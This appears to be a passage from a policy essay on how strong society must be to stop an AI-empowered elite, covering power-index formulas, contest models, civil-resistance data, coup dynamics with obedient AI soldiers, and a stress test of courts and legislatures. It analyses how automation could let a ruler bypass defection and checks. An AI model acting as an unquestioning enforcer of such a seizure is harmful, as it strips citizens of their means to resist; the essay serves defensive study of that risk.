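Society B is ahead of the elite whichever method one chooses, but A is ahead only with the arithmetic mean.

The choice of formula depends on whether one strength can replace the other. With the arithmetic mean, an extra point of organisation always makes up for a lost point of elite dependence. With the geometric mean, a society that loses half of one strength has to double the other to keep the same score. With the minimum, no amount of organisation can make up for low elite dependence.

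All three belong to the same family of averages:

M = [(aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2]^(1/p)

Here a and b are the two strengths, and p sets how easily one can replace the other. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as p approaches negative infinity. Society A exactly matches the elite when p is 0.5, so saying that A is strong enough implies that p is above 0.5.

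The evidence on elite dependence gives some support to a value of p between those that give the minimum and the arithmetic mean. The case of migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates, who are essential but can't safely organise, counts against the arithmetic mean. Oman's generosity counts against the minimum, if fear of revolt explains it. The geometric mean is a reasonable starting point, but evidence from two countries isn't enough to determine p, and its value may change if AI makes revolts easier to suppress.

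The result also depends on the weights, so two experts could agree on every score and still disagree about whether A is in danger. A is ahead of the elite only if organising has a weight above 42% with the arithmetic mean, or above 58% with the geometric mean.

**Uncertainty analysis** shows how much a result might vary, and **sensitivity analysis** shows which scores or choices cause the variation. Suppose that each of society's scores could be wrong by up to one point in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. If the elite's strength stays at 4.5 and both strengths have equal weight, each society's chance of being ahead is:

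| | Society A | Society B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 88% | 88% |
| Geometric mean | 23% | 87% |
| Minimum | 0% | 56% |

For Society A, the choice of method matters more than the errors in the scores. A bigger survey of its unions would do little to settle the question, but research on what organised people can achieve when an elite doesn't need them might. Society B looks safer, but its lead is so small that using the minimum gives it only slightly better than even odds.

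### One index or several indicators

A single number is easier to report and remember than fifteen. Kim and colleagues cite the Human Development Index, which helped widen attention from national income to health and education. They also note that US competition law uses the HHI to assess mergers, which would be much harder with a long list of unrelated facts.

But a stable total can hide a dangerous change. If Society B's score for organising rose from 5 to 8 while its score for elite dependence fell from 5 to 2, the arithmetic mean would stay at 5, even though automation had removed much of the society's leverage. The Human Development Index had a similar weakness until 2010, when its publishers replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean so that high income could no longer fully offset short lives.

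Kim and colleagues would publish a profile of each actor, separate figures for each relationship, and a written report with the details. They don't treat equality as the goal, since a government should arguably have more power than a company to make rules. That is sensible, but it leaves readers without a threshold for when an imbalance should alarm them.

Companies and governments might also improve their scores without giving up any power. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data in ways that helped China and Saudi Arabia. Under an AI power index, a company could move its chips into a joint venture to reduce its ownership share, or release a weak open-weight model to look more open. A government could fund friendly associations to raise its civil society score.

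The elite also supplies much of the data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, and it could stop doing so. Technology companies would also take part in Kim and colleagues' Delphi process, where they could argue for indicators that make them look weak. The process would lose useful expertise without them, so the organisers might let them comment on the indicators but not choose which to use.

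Publicity can improve companies' behaviour for a while. Kim and colleagues cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in which companies and questions the index covered, but it is still a reason not to treat one good year as lasting progress.

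Separate indicators are harder to manipulate all at once, and they show which strength is falling. But an elite's supporters can always point to one that looks healthy. Publishers could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which changes would trigger a warning, such as a sharp fall in the number of people needed to carry out an unlawful order. They could still publish a combined score if they gave it as a range across several weights and aggregation methods. Society A's range would run from 2 to 5 even with equal weights, which would be more informative than a single score of 4.

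The publishers should also prefer data that the elite can't easily alter. A company can use a contract to change who legally owns a data centre, but it is much harder to hide the building or the electricity it uses.

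## How strong society would need to be

Even a perfect index would leave open how much strength is enough. The residents of Tucson were strong enough to win a council vote against a data-centre developer, but they could not have stopped an army. "Strong enough" has no meaning until someone states whom society has to stop, what it has to stop them doing, how long it has, and how large a chance of failure it can accept. Required strength is the least societal strength that meets those conditions. It can vary widely within one country, as these invented cases suggest:

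| Actor | Act to stop | Time available | Acceptable chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Ignoring a safety law | One year | 25% |
| Government | Living off AI revenue and neglecting its citizens | Ten years | 10% |
| Head of state | Staying in office after losing an election | Ten weeks | 1% |

The last column is a value judgement. Society can accept more risk from a company that a court could still restrain later than from a president who may never allow another election.

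### Required strength under two formulas

A contest function turns the strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning. In the difference form, which Acemoglu and Robinson use, society's chance is p = H(x − s), where x and s are the strengths of society and the elite and H is the distribution of luck. Solving for x gives the required strength:

x = s + H⁻¹(p)

Here H⁻¹(p) is the lead that gives society a chance p of winning. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier worked example, society needs a lead of 0.51 for a 90% chance of winning. That means a strength of 0.91 against an elite with strength 0.4, and 1.21 against an elite with strength 0.7. Strengths in the model can't exceed 1, so no society could meet the second requirement.

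The economist Gordon Tullock used a different form in 1980 to study people who spend money to win government favours. In his contest, the ratio of the strengths counts:

p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + sᵐ)

x = s × (p / (1 − p))^(1/m)

When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. A higher m makes the stronger side more likely to win. The table shows how strong society would need to be under each formula.

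| Acceptable chance of failure | Difference form: lead over the elite | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | Equal strength | Equal strength |
| 25% | 0.27 | 3 times the elite's | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 0.51 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 1% | 0.93 | 99 times | 9.9 times |

If society's strength can't exceed 1, it could stop an elite nine times out of ten only if the elite's strength were at most 0.49 in the difference form. In the ratio form, the limit is 0.33 when m is 2 and 0.11 when m is 1.

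Even in the model's inclusive state, where both sides reach 1, society wins only half the time. Those odds may be tolerable when the prize is this year's income and the loser can try again, but they would be much less tolerable if one defeat prevented any later contest.

Nobody appears to have estimated which formula fits a contest over AI. Acemoglu and Robinson cite evidence from international relations that contest functions apply to real conflicts, but for their own numerical illustration they assume that luck follows a bell-shaped curve that stops at −1 and 1. With that curve, a 90% chance of winning requires a lead of 0.48, close to the 0.51 above. A 99% chance requires 0.77 instead of 0.93, so the choice of curve matters more when the desired chance of winning is higher.

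The two forms also give different results for very weak societies. A society with no strength always loses in the ratio form, but in the difference form it still beats an elite with a strength of 0.4 about 16% of the time, through luck alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who compared the forms in 1989, thought the difference form was closer to military experience.

Society may only need to stop the elite from winning, rather than win itself. Acemoglu and Robinson mention a version of the ratio form with an extra constant in the denominator, which leaves some chance that neither side wins. If the elite's strength, the constant and m are all 1, society needs a strength of 18 for a 90% chance of winning, but only 8 for a 90% chance of stopping the elite from winning. Blocking a president's decree should therefore take less strength than replacing him.

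Society needs to be stronger if it faces repeated attempts to seize power. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each of five independent attempts, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. To keep the total risk at 10%, society's chance of failing to stop each attempt can be only about 2%. That requires society to lead by 0.81 in the difference form, or to be 47 times as strong as the elite in the ratio form with m at 1.

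### The record of mass campaigns

The closest thing to a historical benchmark is a dataset of campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, built it with Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they concluded that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones.

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains the criteria for choosing and judging the 323 campaigns. Each needed at least 1,000 participants and had to seek more than reform. A campaign counted as a full success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. These rules exclude the US civil rights movement and make India's independence movement a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

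Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019. By then, 565 campaigns had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been under 34% since 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8%. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) describes the recent rates for nonviolent campaigns as the lowest in more than a century.

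Even in the best decade, the chance of success was far below 90%. In the difference form, with the same luck as before, a 65% chance of success corresponds to a lead of 0.15 and a 34% chance to a deficit of 0.16. This conversion is rough because people choose when to start a campaign. If organising became easier, for example, more movements might start before they had enough support to win.

Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to the movements themselves. At their peaks, nonviolent campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns also came to rely more on demonstrations and less on general strikes. In a later interview with Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth puts more emphasis on governments, which have learned to control information, provoke violence within movements and keep their security forces loyal.

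The comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns is now in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found that Chenoweth and Stephan's book had misreported some results in favour of civil resistance, and that modest changes to the statistical models could change the conclusions. They argue that the data don't support a large, general advantage for nonviolence, but they don't claim that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan's page for the book lists an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026.

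How strong society would need to be depends less on that comparison than on the success rates themselves, which may be too high. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reproduced the book's results on nonviolent effectiveness but discussed how researchers may have overlooked some campaigns. If they missed mainly small movements that failed early, the true success rates are lower than the reported ones.

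Overthrowing an established government is also a different task from stopping an elected one that is taking power step by step. Harvard Magazine cites a V-Dem study of 96 episodes of democratic backsliding between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70% of which ended in authoritarian rule. Most countries whose democracies broke down later recovered, especially in the last 30 years. A society may therefore be too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough to reverse it, if the new rulers haven't entrenched themselves.

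### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth is best known for the claim that no government has withstood a movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States, that is nearly 12 million people. The rule is attractive because it seems to give a single number for how strong society would need to be.

The 3.5% rule has exceptions. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that a movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 despite mobilising over 6% of the population. Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. Crossing the threshold is therefore not always enough, and it isn't necessary either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth calls the rule a tendency and warns that organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter as much as numbers.

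People are more willing to join a movement that seems about to win, which may also explain part of the link between a movement's size and its success. A huge crowd may be a sign that the government is already collapsing. If a movement brought out the same number of people earlier, for example by paying for buses, it might not get the same result.

Very large movements are rare, so the failure rate among them is hard to estimate. If twenty campaigns had passed the threshold and two had failed, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%.

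The people who turn out to protest are usually only a small share of a movement's supporters. In a passage quoted by Commons Library, an online archive for activists, Chenoweth says there is no way to calculate how much popular support a movement needs without comprehensive opinion polls. These polls are hardest to run under the governments that movements most want to remove.

### When soldiers can't change sides

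Large crowds often win without defeating an army, because some of the people the government relies on stop obeying it. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin among the protesters. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

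Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* supports the view of coups as coordination games. He interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and compiled data on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He argued that most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and ending up on the losing side, so the side that convinces them it has already won can prevail with few troops.

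If Singh is right, how strong society needs to be depends partly on when it acts. A court ruling or a large march on the first day could convince wavering officers that the coup will fail, but the same ruling a week later might change nothing.

AI soldiers under one person's control would have no such coordination problem, and no relatives among the protesters. Suppose ten units guard a capital, and the ruler falls if at least five refuse to act against protesters. If the crowd is large enough to give each unit a 50% chance of refusing, and the units decide independently, the ruler falls 62% of the time. If obedient AI soldiers replace four of the units, his chance of falling drops to 11%. If they replace six, it drops to zero, because only four units could still refuse.

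With four units automated, the protesters could restore the original odds by raising each remaining unit's chance of refusing from 50% to 79%, which a bigger crowd might achieve. With six automated, no crowd is big enough to win by getting the remaining units to refuse.

Bahrain may be an early example of this problem. The government had help from Saudi troops, who had fewer ties to the protesters. The case is a reason not to apply the 3.5% rule to a government whose enforcers have no ties to the public, although a single case can't show that the foreign troops were decisive.

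Automation could also remove some of the luck that helps weaker sides. In the difference form, a society that is 0.3 behind the elite wins 23% of the time if luck has a standard deviation of 0.4. If loyal machines cut the standard deviation to 0.1, that society would win about once in 740 attempts. A society stronger than the elite would benefit, because the lead it needed for a 90% chance of winning would shrink from 0.51 to 0.13.

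A ruler may need chip suppliers, engineers, banks or foreign buyers long after he stops needing infantry, and they could still defect. Chenoweth's recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that even a small movement can set off a cascade of defections by targeting the right supporters of the ruler. In a partly automated state, it may be more useful to count the people the ruler still needs, and how many of them might refuse to cooperate, than to count protesters.

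### Time as a separate requirement

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Around two and a half hours later, 190 members of parliament who had got into the building voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The constitution already required a president to do so if a majority of parliament demanded it, so nobody had to negotiate that night over who could decide.

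Society can stop an act only if it responds before the act is complete:

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time the elite needs

Suppose a court takes two days to learn of an unlawful order, five to reach a decision and three to have it enforced. It can stop a plan that takes a month, but not one that takes a week. Adding judges or supporters helps only if it speeds up one of those steps.

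The chance of stopping the elite is therefore the chance of responding in time multiplied by the chance of winning after a timely response. If society has only an 80% chance of responding in time, no amount of strength can give it a 90% chance overall. Against an elite at 0.4 in the difference form, even a 5% chance of being too late raises society's required strength from 0.91 to 1.05, which is above the maximum. This calculation treats a late response as a failure, which is too pessimistic if people can still reverse what the elite has done.

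AI could shorten the time an elite needs to seize power. Forethought expects that AI systems far beyond today's could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will automatically work at the speed of AI. But seizing power also involves moving equipment and getting the public to accept a new ruler, which may still take weeks.

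Society can respond faster if it prepares. In March 1920, a general strike and many civil servants' refusal to cooperate helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup in Berlin, in less than a week. The unions already had the members and local branches to organise a strike. Chenoweth and Stephan's benchmark counts a campaign as a success if it achieves its goals within a year of its peak, which could be far too slow to stop a coup.

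If power shifts gradually, society may have ten years to act but spend nine of them without noticing the shift, or without agreeing that anything is wrong. No single event marks the point when the government stops needing people's taxes, so people may not learn there was a deadline until it has passed.

### The case that no useful estimate is possible

Sceptics could accept the formulas and still argue that nobody will ever have enough evidence to use them. Even if every attempt to seize power failed, researchers would need 29 comparable attempts to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that society stops fewer than 90% of them. No country has had that many attempts involving advanced AI.

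The strengths are also hard to judge in advance. Chenoweth notes that observers considered Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan and several others immovable until mass movements toppled them, and then said they had been weak all along. Anyone estimating in 2018 how strong Sudanese society needed to be would probably have guessed too high. The same method might produce an underestimate for a country whose soldiers would obey any order.

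Thresholds may also stop working once people know about them. A government that believes the 3.5% rule can restrict assemblies before a movement reaches that size, and organisers may pursue the number and neglect the relationships that keep a movement together. The fall in success rates since the 1990s is consistent with governments learning from earlier campaigns.

These objections are strong against giving one number for required strength, but weaker against the claim that a particular society is too weak in a particular case. If a parliament needs a month to meet and the action takes a week, parliament can't stop it, whichever contest function is right.

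### A stress test instead of a threshold

US bank regulators faced a similar problem in 2009. They couldn't say how much capital would make a bank safe in every crisis, so they tested whether each of the 19 largest banks could survive one specified recession. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

A stress test of society would also start with one scenario. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the government to carry on as if he had won. AI systems do much of the government's administrative work, and his successor is due to take office in ten days. The testers list each body that could object and ask whether it would notice, whether it would object if it did, and whether it could then act effectively in time. The probabilities below are invented.

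| Body | Would see it | Would object | Could act in time | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| Legislature | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Senior officials | 70% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
| Supplier of the government's AI | 60% | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| Unions and associations | 90% | 70% | 30% | 19% |

If the five bodies act independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them acts effectively in time. But they depend on each other. A court needs officials to enforce its rulings, and legislators may wait to see what the army does. The bodies may also share a weakness. If all five rely on the same AI service for information, and there is a one-in-five chance that it fails them all, the 74% chance drops to 60%.

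The individual entries are more useful than the total. Unions would probably notice and object, but too slowly, so they might gain most from agreeing in advance on what would trigger a strike. The AI supplier could act quickly but might not want to, so a contract stating its duties in a constitutional crisis could help more than faster communication.

The test should also cover what AI each body has. Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with several independent institutions, and Hadshar supports giving several branches of government access to the best systems. In the example, suppose AI helped the courts check evidence and draft rulings faster, raising their chance of acting in time from 50% to 80%. The total would then rise from 74% to 83%.

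This gain depends on the courts keeping access to their AI during the crisis. If it runs under a contract the president controls, or on computers his government can shut down, the testers should rerun the scenario without it. They should also check whether each body has enough computing power and staff who know how to use the system. Citizens need access to AI too. Chenoweth's laboratory at Harvard has been studying whether AI tools could help movements plan and find weak points among a regime's supporters.

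Experts will disagree about the probabilities, as they would about the weights in an index, but they can settle some of these disagreements by testing. A court can measure how quickly it could hear an emergency case, and a union can time how long it takes to reach its members. Whether officials would object is harder to test, because people may not know how they would behave under threat.

### Exercises so far

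People have run similar exercises. In June 2020, the Transition Integrity Project had former officials, campaign staff and others play out four versions of that year's US presidential election. Every version except a decisive win for Joe Biden led to street violence and a political crisis. In May and June 2024, the Democracy Futures Project ran five exercises, with about 175 participants, on how a president with authoritarian aims might use the office and how others might respond.

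Both projects tested a government run by people, so neither provides much evidence about one in which machines carry out the orders. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players act as governments and AI companies. The game focuses on the race to develop AI, but its organisers could adapt it to test whether courts, legislatures and unions could stop one of the winners.

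Role-play is limited as evidence because players don't risk prison or their jobs, and a few games can't establish how likely an outcome is. The games are better at revealing problems such as a missing phone number, an unclear law or two bodies that are each waiting for the other to act first.

An exercise can also do harm. The German army's war game of 1932 helped persuade its leaders to seek a compromise with the Nazis. A published exercise that made society look helpless could likewise discourage officials from resisting, and a detailed one could help someone planning to seize power decide when to act. Organisers could publish the weaknesses they found in general terms and give the details only to the bodies responsible for fixing those weaknesses.
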